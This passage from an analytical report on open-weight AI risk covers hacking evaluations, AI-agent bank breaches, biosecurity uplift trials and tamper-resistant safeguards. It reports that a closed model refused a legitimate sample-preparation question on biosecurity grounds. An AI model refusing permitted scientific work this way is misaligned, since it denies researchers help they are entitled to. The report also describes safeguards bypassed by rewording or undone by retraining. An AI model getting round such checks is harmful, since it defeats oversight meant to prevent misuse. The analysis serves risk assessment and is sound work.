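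Attacks on known flaws still matter because many organisations are slow to install fixes. Japan's institute suggests using test results to help these organisations decide which flaws to fix first. A company would give a flaw higher priority if it uses the affected software and a model that anyone can download has built a working attack on that flaw. The institute has not tested whether this would improve on existing ways of ranking flaws. The approach would give security staff some benefit from tests that otherwise mainly serve policymakers.

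Despite these limits, comparisons between models are fairly trustworthy. The test networks are equally unrealistic for open and closed models, and several testers using different methods have found that models are improving rapidly and that open models lag closed ones by months rather than years. The tests are a much less reliable guide to how many real attacks would succeed.

### How the safeguards performed

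AISI reported that the safeguards in the open-weight models hardly affected its evaluations. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the refusals were inconsistent and did not stop AISI from finishing its tests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not keep the model from trying to build attacks or break into the simulated network.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards more closely. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without any stated bad intent. Its refusals seem to have depended more on how a request was worded than on what it would produce.

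GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show that the model could help anyone make a weapon. CAISI (2026) tested only attempts to get past the safeguards with prompts.

The harshest findings come from Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits if customers and governments see open ones as unsafe. Fasano and colleagues at the company reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Given Anthropic's interest in the result, an independent repeat of the test would be useful, but the finding agrees with what the two government institutes saw in earlier Chinese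 models. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

### The South Korean bank breaches

News emerged on 30 September 2026 that hackers had broken into South Korean financial companies. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that at least seven firms lost data on at least 68,000 people, including names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing history. Shinhan Bank said about 25,000 of its customers were affected. Two other large banks, KB Kookmin and Hana, reported only 119 and 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026).

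Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese tool that uses AI to look for weaknesses in a computer system and plan how to exploit them. Security professionals use such tools to test their clients' defences. On 6 October, President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that AI agents had carried out at least some of the attacks. By then the police had opened a full investigation, according to CNA's *South Korea's Lee says AI appears to have been used* (2026).

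The evidence about open-weight models comes from a report that the American security firm CrowdStrike published the next day. CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker had used ARTEX with three AI models: GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 (Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). The first two are Chinese open-weight models. Grok 4.6 comes from the American company xAI and is apparently closed. The attacker ran all three through Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a model carry out tasks on a computer. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money, but it had not identified anyone, and the police were still trying to find out whether one person or a group was responsible.

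The breaches and the use of ARTEX are well supported, because the banks reported their losses and Korean investigators found traces of the tool. The claim that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is credible but depends on one company's analysis. The public accounts from early October do not show which model did what. GLM-5.3 might have found the weaknesses that let the attacker in, or done routine work while Grok 4.6 or the attacker handled the difficult parts.

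It is also unclear whether the open weights made any difference. Z.AI and DeepSeek offer their models both for download and through their own online services. If the attacker used those services, the companies could have stepped in, and the breaches would be evidence that the companies' safeguards were weak, not that published weights are especially dangerous. If the attacker ran downloaded copies, nobody outside could have seen or stopped that use. The attacker also appears to have used a closed American model in the same attacks, which suggests that the attacker did not depend on open weights alone.

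President Lee said AI now allowed people without specialised skills to hack with ease. He may be right, but the bank attacks are weak evidence for this until investigators know who carried them out, because a skilled hacker could have used the same tools to work faster. Within days of the first reports, Park (2026) raised the possibility in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* that the banks' own defences may have mattered as much as the models. Usage records from Z.AI and DeepSeek could show whether the attacker used their services, but investigators would need the cooperation of those companies or the Chinese authorities to obtain them.

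## Why do experts disagree about how much risk a release adds?

Experts disagree partly because they compare a release with different things. Someone who compares a new open-weight model with a search engine may find that it adds a lot of risk, while someone who compares it with models people can already download may find that it adds almost none, and both can be right. Experts also make different predictions about what attackers, defenders and rival developers will do, and they differ on how much risk is worth accepting for the benefits.

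### What marginal risk measures

The marginal risk of a release is the harm to expect if the developer publishes the weights, minus the harm to expect if it doesn't:

marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

E, the expected value, is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year. If publishing a model raised that chance to 1.1%, the marginal risk of publishing it would be 100 expected deaths a year. Marginal risk can also be negative, if the release helps defenders more than attackers.

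The risk a release adds is the difference between what happens if the developer publishes the weights and what happens if it doesn't, and nobody can observe both. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* called measuring this marginal risk "extremely difficult" even for someone who could perfectly predict what future models will do.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest method for estimating how much risk a release adds. It adapts a procedure from computer security into six steps and applies them to sexual images made of people without their consent.

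| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Individuals and online groups make images of public figures or people they know |
| Existing risk | How much harm happens without open models | People already used Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had made over 100,000 images with older techniques |
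| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Platforms remove images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals between them |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | Users can adapt a model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use the adapted copy |
| Ease of defending | Whether defences can catch up | Nobody can contain models that run on a phone, but platforms can act against copies made for this purpose |
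| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Published models will stay in use even if later ones are safer |

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here. They concluded that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, because attackers already had good automated tools and defenders could use AI too. At the time, they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find such flaws, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers had. The hacking tests and the South Korean bank breaches of 2026 are reasons to redo the analysis of software flaws.

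Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. For example, researchers had shown that open language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues called the studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. The studies covered different steps, which helps explain why people who cited them failed to address each other's arguments.

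The method's inventors acknowledge that it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of and does not show how to weigh added risk against the benefits of a release. Several of them worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the method doesn't favour either side. An analyst who completes all six steps honestly can conclude that a release is dangerous, as the inventors did for sexual images.

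### The choice of baseline

Experts measure the risk a release adds against at least three baselines, and the choice of baseline can matter more than the test results. Suppose that 15% of novices can complete a dangerous task with help from a new open-weight model. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Novices who succeed without the new model | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
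| No AI, only search engines and textbooks | 5% | 10 percentage points |
| Closed models with their safeguards on | 8% | 7 points |
| Open models already published | 14% | 1 point |

The first row shows how much AI helps at all, the second how much difference openness makes, and the third how much this one release changes. A government deciding whether to permit open weights in general should care most about the second row, while a company deciding whether to upload one more model will naturally look at the third.

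In 2025, OpenAI compared versions of its gpt-oss models that it had retrained for harmful purposes with two baselines, its closed model o3 and other open models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the retrained versions did worse at biology and hacking than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its danger threshold. Compared with other open models, they might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well.

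Reflection AI used the most lenient of the three when it published its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, meaning no material change "relative to comparable open-weight models". On a test of practical virology knowledge, Beam answered 52% of the questions correctly, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Although that gap looks alarming, Beam only tied for third place when Reflection AI compared it with 12 other open models, so its score looks ordinary by that standard.

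Reflection AI also gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous flu virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. The company concluded that neither model materially helped novices. That may be right, since almost everyone failed, but no group worked without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the models helped the few who scored any points.

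Using closed models as the baseline is also difficult, because their safeguards sometimes fail. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. If criminals can trick a closed model into helping them, an open model adds less risk than it would if the closed model's safeguards worked.

A baseline can also change over time. Tse and colleagues recommend the strictest checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones and lighter checks for those well below them. As the best closed models improve, a model that would have needed the strictest checks last year could qualify for lighter ones this year without being any less dangerous. Their framework partly guards against this by setting fixed "red lines". If a model crosses one, the developer should suspend the release, whatever its rivals have done. They also argue that these limits should be lower for open models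 than for closed ones, because an open release reaches every kind of attacker at once.

### Ten small steps

The International AI Safety Report warns that comparing each release with the last one can let a large danger build up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 100,000 people starts at 1%, and a regulator approves any release that raises the current chance by no more than a tenth. Ten developers then each publish a model that raises it by the full tenth.

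| Release | Yearly chance afterwards | Added by this release |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.00% | |
| First | 1.10% | 0.10 points |
| Fifth | 1.61% | 0.15 points |
| Tenth | 2.59% | 0.24 points |

No single release added more than about a quarter of a percentage point to the risk, but together the releases raised expected deaths from 1,000 a year to about 2,590. A regulator could prevent this by limiting the total risk. If the limit were 2%, the eighth release would push the total over it, even though that model would be no worse than the seventh under the old rule. Tse and colleagues suggest a weaker remedy, in which developers periodically review whether the accumulated risk calls for a new threshold.

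Developers make the serious objection that refusing to publish a model achieves nothing if a rival publishes an equivalent one anyway. *Beyond the Binary* describes the same situation as a failure of governance, because one company can consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent one with hardly any testing.

How much a refusal achieves depends on how likely the rival is to publish and how soon. Let r be the yearly harm the release would add, q the probability that a rival publishes an equivalent model, t the delay in years before it does, and T the number of years over which the model would matter. Then

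harm avoided by refusing = r × [q × t + (1 − q) × T]

The first release in the example added 100 expected deaths a year. Suppose the model would matter for five years. If a rival is certain to publish after three months, refusing to release it avoids 25 expected deaths. If no rival would ever publish, refusing avoids 500. If the developer is 90% sure that the rival will publish, refusing avoids about 72, and 50 of those come from the 10% chance that the rival holds back. The developer therefore has to be very confident that the rival will publish before it can say that its own decision makes no difference.

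The reply is stronger for some companies than for others. In November 2026, the five developers ranked just behind Moonshot had open models that were almost as capable as one another, so users would have lost little if any one of them had withheld its model. Moonshot was well ahead of all five, so withholding Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have kept its abilities out of public hands for longer.

Withholding a model can also fail if someone rebuilds it. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, of whether AI agents can re-create specialised biology tools from limited public information. As agents get better at this, developers achieve less by keeping such tools private.

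Every developer in the example could truthfully reply that another would have published, but the ten releases together would still have more than doubled the yearly risk. The developers could have avoided this increase only by holding back together.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about biological weapons uses the first baseline, no AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests switched off.

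The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks, which together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a harmless stand-in. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The participants got no instructions and had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

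Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The difference is far too small to show that AI helped or hurt. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, though chance could still explain that gap. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

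The trial was too small to decide between sceptics, who can cite its main result, and worried biologists, who can cite the intermediate steps, because far fewer people succeeded than planned. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62. So a huge effect is unlikely for the models used in the trial, but a modest one is quite possible.

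Those models were old by the time the results came out in February 2026. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and the researchers chose the models that then scored best on biology tests. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Any study that takes eight weeks in a laboratory and months of analysis will have this problem while models improve so fast.

The trial also does not measure what open weights add, because all the models were closed. But with their filters off, they reasonably approximated models that people could download later. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to the open models of early 2026, but less so to those of the following autumn.

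### Was it the hands or the advice?

The trial surprised people because AI models had done well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. One explanation for the poor laboratory results is a lack of tacit knowledge, skill that people get only from practice, such as seeing at a glance whether cells are healthy. If that lack is the main obstacle, better chatbots won't remove it.

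Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the participants' notebooks and chat records. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a list of 17, a task done on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

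That raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). The higher figure may be an overestimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, bad advice from the models seems to have caused many of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they think a repeat of the trial could show a larger effect.

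Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that, on biology tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. The AI group's answers were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet group's, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). AI therefore helps a great deal with planning and analysis, but it is still unclear how much of that help carries over to laboratory work.

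Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is weak protection because the simplest routes to causing harm need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. But only one person in 17 finished the three core tasks, even with all the equipment and materials supplied. A real attacker would have to obtain those, work with a dangerous virus and avoid notice.

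### What forecasters expect

Trials measure skill in a laboratory, but estimating how often that skill would lead to an attack still takes judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice asked experts for such estimates.

The first study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The median specialist estimated a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most specialists expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models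 and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had already done so by April 2025.

Taken literally, the specialists' answers implied that the risk was already about 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters, including 47 biosecurity or virology experts, the median estimate was again 0.3%. The second survey used a slightly different definition of an outbreak and a different mix of people, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that forecasters may treat a test score as alarming in advance and then discount it once a model achieves it.

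The forecasters in the second survey also disagreed widely. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that a quarter of them put the annual chance at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more. The upper figure is 200 times the lower one, so for an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, the two figures would mean 1,000 and 5 expected deaths a year. The forecasts also include laboratory accidents, so they measure the total risk rather than the part due to AI or, more narrowly, to open weights.

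The same people had predicted the results of the laboratory trial before they saw them.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists, of whom there were only 17, overestimated the novices most. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 kept it the same. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, partly because they had seen one another's forecasts.

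Parry and colleagues then asked what would happen if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. The median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. So the forecasters thought a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would roughly double the risk, presumably because few people with the skill would want to cause an outbreak. They did not expect such a gain soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat, which may be too low if 2026 models do give much better advice.

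The first study comes closest to addressing open weights. Its specialists put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. They lowered it to 0.4% if the best models stayed closed and resisted attempts to trick them, and companies selling synthetic DNA had to check their customers and orders. The specialists judged these measures together, so their estimates do not show how much of the drop came from keeping weights closed. If the checks on DNA orders account for most of it, governments could get most of the protection without restricting any model.

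### Attackers and defenders in software

A release could lower the total risk if defenders gained more from it than attackers. The case for this is strongest in software, where a company can use a model to find flaws in its own code before anyone attacks, and one fix can protect every customer who installs it. Kapoor and colleagues add that defenders have better access to their own systems than outsiders, so they can use AI to watch for signs of an attack. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let defenders adapt a model to their own networks and depend less on a few providers. When a closed model refused to analyse the break-in at Hugging Face, the company completed the analysis with an open one.

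Attackers have advantages too. They need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Attackers also don't need a manager's approval or a budget for new security staff. Many organisations are slow to install fixes, and a model that does well on ExploitBench can help build an attack from a published fix. This makes publishing any fix more dangerous for those who haven't installed it.

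Whether an open model helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on the target. A large software company with a skilled security team can use a new model within days. A small hospital running old software may get no benefit from it and face more attacks. People who say that open models help defenders tend to be thinking of organisations like the software company, while their critics tend to be thinking of ones like the hospital. Tse and colleagues leave open which side gains more overall, since that depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers get better models.

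### Attackers and defenders in biology

The argument that defenders have the advantage is harder to make in biology. In July 2026 Anthropic objected to the claim, in the technology companies' letter on open models, that broad access necessarily helps defenders more. It argued that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence takes years to develop and deliver even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. Anthropic sells closed models, but the argument does not depend on who makes it, and Anthropic presented it as a concern for testing to confirm or refute.

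Supporters of openness reply that a model is only one of the things an attacker needs. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) lists other places to stop misuse, including the companies that make synthetic DNA. Screening by these companies applies regardless of which model an attacker used, but a model might help an attacker evade it. Reflection AI measured whether open models could disguise dangerous DNA sequences from screening software. Kimi K3 did best, with an average score of 46.2% on a scale where 100% would mean a convincing design every time. The test was a simulation with ten sequences and no real orders, so it does not show that a DNA company would have been fooled.

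Models that refuse to discuss biology also hinder scientists working on medicine and public health. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) tested several models with a question about preparing patient samples for genetic testing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open models answered, and a molecular biologist graded the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek at 85%, above the 75% he gave Claude Opus 5. The test used only one question and one judge, but it shows that safeguards can hinder legitimate scientific work. Developers could reduce this problem by giving verified scientists access to a less restricted closed model, so the finding supports better access more strongly than it supports publishing weights.

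On balance, the argument that attackers have the advantage is much stronger in biology than in software. That argument matters only if open models can help a novice get most of the way to building a biological weapon, and the evidence so far doesn't show that they can.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could check, some are about the future, and some would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts and the forecasts.

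| Question | What kind of disagreement it is | What could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Do current open models help novices finish laboratory work? | Data | A larger trial with current models |
| Do closed models refuse what open ones answer? | Data | The same requests put to both |
| Would a rival soon publish an equivalent model? | Forecast | Records of how quickly rivals have caught up |
| Will defenders adapt faster than attackers? | Forecast | Data on how fast organisations install fixes |
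| How often would greater skill lead to an attack? | Forecast | Very little, because attacks are so rare |
| How much added risk is worth the benefits? | Values | Argument and political decisions |
| Who has to prove their case, the developer or the critic? | Values | Argument and political decisions |

A better trial would give one group only the internet, one a closed model with its safeguards, one an older open model and one the new release. Hong and colleagues compared closed models with the internet, and Reflection AI compared two open models with each other, so neither could isolate what openness adds. If 6% of novices succeed without AI, each group would need about 350 people, by a standard calculation, for a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The total of 1,400 would be nine times the size of the biggest trial so far.

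Forecasters revise their estimates in response to data, as the second survey showed, but some forecasts are almost impossible to check. If 2028 passes without an epidemic caused by humans, that outcome will be consistent with both a forecast of 0.005% and one of 1%. It might take decades of events to show which was more accurate, so officials will have to act while the experts still disagree widely.

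The disagreement over values is easiest to see when people have the same evidence. AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of unacceptable risk, because restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few large companies. *Beyond the Binary* argues that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, because nobody can recall a model once it is released. People on both sides could accept the forecasters' median of 0.3% and still disagree about who should have to prove what.

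Experts also disagree because their priorities differ. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that when the effects of open models are uncertain, people tend to rely on whichever benefits or risks concern them most, such as scientific progress, national security or the power of large companies. Experts may also be thinking about different periods. Some who favour publishing today's models would oppose publishing much more capable ones, so two people may seem to disagree when they are talking about different models.

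Calculating expected harm does not settle these questions, because a certain loss of 100 lives and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100,000 have the same expected harm. Many people would spend more to prevent the second, which could overwhelm hospitals and governments. Others would give priority to the certain victims.

The choice of baseline also depends partly on values. Even experts who share the forecast that a rival would publish the same model may disagree about whether that excuses the developer who publishes first. Someone who thinks companies are responsible for what they themselves release will not accept a comparison with what others would have done.

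## Can safeguards be made to survive release?

Safeguards can survive some tampering if the developer builds them in during training, but researchers have shown this only in small models and mainly for knowledge of biology. Safeguards added to a finished model are much easier to undo once the weights are public.

This technical question divides experts on policy because the answer determines governments' options. If developers can leave dangerous abilities out of a model, they can publish its weights at little risk, and supporters of openness get most of what they want. Otherwise, everyone who downloads the model gets those abilities too, and officials must either accept that or try to keep the weights private.

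Experts read the early results differently. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that it is "far too early to dismiss" the new methods, and they want companies that publish weights to invest as much in making them safe. Casper and colleagues point out that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work too burdensome for most attackers. Anthropic argued in July 2026 that testing should decide whether the risks of open models can be reduced. Experts who expect the methods to work can support open release on conditions, while those who doubt them have more reason to want the strongest models kept closed.

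### Protections added after training

Developers build most safeguards into a model late in training, by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. The model still has the dangerous knowledge but has learned not to share it. Researchers have tried to erase the knowledge itself, an approach called "unlearning". One of the best unlearning methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing when it deals with a harmful subject.

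*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that retraining consistently undoes these methods within several hundred steps (small adjustments of the weights), and often far fewer. The methods probably suppress knowledge without removing it, so a little further training brings it back.

Some developers also publish separate filters for others to run alongside an open model. In summer 2026, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Such a filter helps a business stop its customers from misusing a model, but an attacker can leave the filter off.

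### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Prompting can't extract information that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in a joint project between AISI and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models. They trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. They then tried to teach the second group the missing material.

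Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter had two stages. A program first checked each document against a list of terms connected with dangerous biology and passed those containing fewer than two, which made up more than 90% of the total. A small AI model then judged the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training. For the main phase of training, the researchers used the term list alone and discarded about 8% of the documents. For the final phase, they compared the term list with the full two-stage filter, which discarded about half as much.

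The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Some of the questions are easy to guess. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46%, while blind guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

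The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on biology papers, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood. Harmless retraining on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but not the filtering. If such retraining removed a model's protection, a hospital could strip it out by accident while adapting the model to its own records.

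The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of what the models originally trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of retraining could probably run thousands. They think getting good training material would be harder. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. If that is right, filtering would hold back an amateur or a small group far better than a state.

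Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information that someone supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, and the two methods worked better together than either alone, but even the combination did not resist every mix of attacks the researchers tried. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can already find the information gains less from having a model explain it. The models were also weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained as chatbots. Multiple-choice questions measure what a model knows but don't establish whether it could help a novice in a laboratory.

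The researchers also added false statements about dangerous biology to the training data, hoping to make the models even harder to retrain. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the false material made them more familiar with the subject.

EleutherAI's team was surprised that removing so much text did so little damage, according to *Deep Ignorance*, its summary of the project. The team concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

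Public and private partners both contributed to the project. EleutherAI led the training and filtering, and Stephen Casper, a researcher at AISI, led the tests of how well the protections held. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the chips used to develop the filters, and the tampering tests ran on Isambard, a British research computer. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea, told Fortune (2025) that such work is rare in public research because it is slow and expensive. She said large AI companies can afford it but are "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

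### Where filtering works less well

OpenAI also filtered the training data of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, with a more discouraging result. It reused an earlier model's filters and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. After they trained both models to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss had about as much biology knowledge as its general ability would predict.

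Halving the material may not be enough, since a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter a great deal, but they find it hard to compare methods precisely because companies often don't say how much data they removed. They conclude from the studies so far that filtering works best when the developer removes text on an entire field of science or engineering, and that it works poorly on narrow topics and on general behaviour such as rudeness or willingness to go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model learns precise scientific facts from a small share of its documents, whereas it needs no precise knowledge to be abusive.

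Hacking is harder still to filter out, because defenders and attackers use much the same skills. Moonshot's cuts to the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, had only a modest effect. A model can also gain hacking skills after its original training, as GLM-5.3 did. According to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company started from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from later training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.AI rewarded the model for finding flaws in software, and that its ability to exploit them then grew more than the company had intended. Because the model gained that ability through practice, removing documents about hacking from its original training data would probably not have prevented this.

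Casper and colleagues raise a similar worry about knowledge. Language models can sometimes infer general facts from scattered hints, and nobody can yet predict which abilities a model will develop from a given set of documents. A more capable model might therefore infer the knowledge that a filter was meant to exclude.

These results narrow the policy dispute more for biology than for software. Filtering has worked best in biology, where attackers probably have the greatest advantage and far fewer users need the dangerous details. It has worked worst in software, where defenders have the strongest case for access to a capable open model. A government could reasonably ask developers to filter out dangerous biology without expecting filtering to deal with hacking.

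### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with the knowledge and one without, but training a leading model twice would cost too much. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both versions from one training run. The work comes from the company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic.

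Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of extra artificial neurons, or "module", to each layer of the model for every risky subject. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. When it trains on text about virology, it can draw on everything it has already learned, but the new learning goes mostly or entirely into the virology module. Developers can then delete the module to remove that knowledge, or keep it to give a trusted user the full model. With four modules, a single training run yields 16 possible versions.

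| Experiment | Size of model | Subjects in the modules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 26 million weights | Four story topics out of 48, such as aliens | Removing a topic was almost the same as never having trained on it |
| Web text, code and scientific papers | 800 million | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialist kind of code | Removal worked nearly as well as filtering and held up about as well under malicious retraining |
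| Seven models of increasing size | 50 million to 5 billion | Risky subjects, including virology | The larger the model, the further removal set it back relative to an ordinary model of the same size |

In the second experiment, an unlearning method applied to a finished model failed in the usual way, because retraining restored nearly all the lost knowledge. GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training text had no topic label, which is encouraging because nobody can label the whole internet accurately.

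The last row of the table should be read with caution, because Roland and colleagues measure a model's knowledge relative to an ordinary model of the same size. The score is how far through its training the ordinary model reached the same level, so 0.5 means that the model does as well as the ordinary one did halfway through. On this scale, removal works better as models grow. But the larger models still know more about the removed subject than the smaller ones do, and an attacker cares about what a model knows, not how it compares with others of its size.

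Roland and colleagues present GRAM mainly as a way to control who can use which abilities. A developer releasing open weights could delete the risky modules, publish the rest, and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories through an API. This would partly address scientists' complaints that safeguards hinder their work.

It is far too early to rely on GRAM. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 560 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiments. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks. Roland and colleagues still have to work out how to turn such a model into a chatbot. Some dangerous abilities may also be so mixed up with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

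### OpenAI's worst-case test

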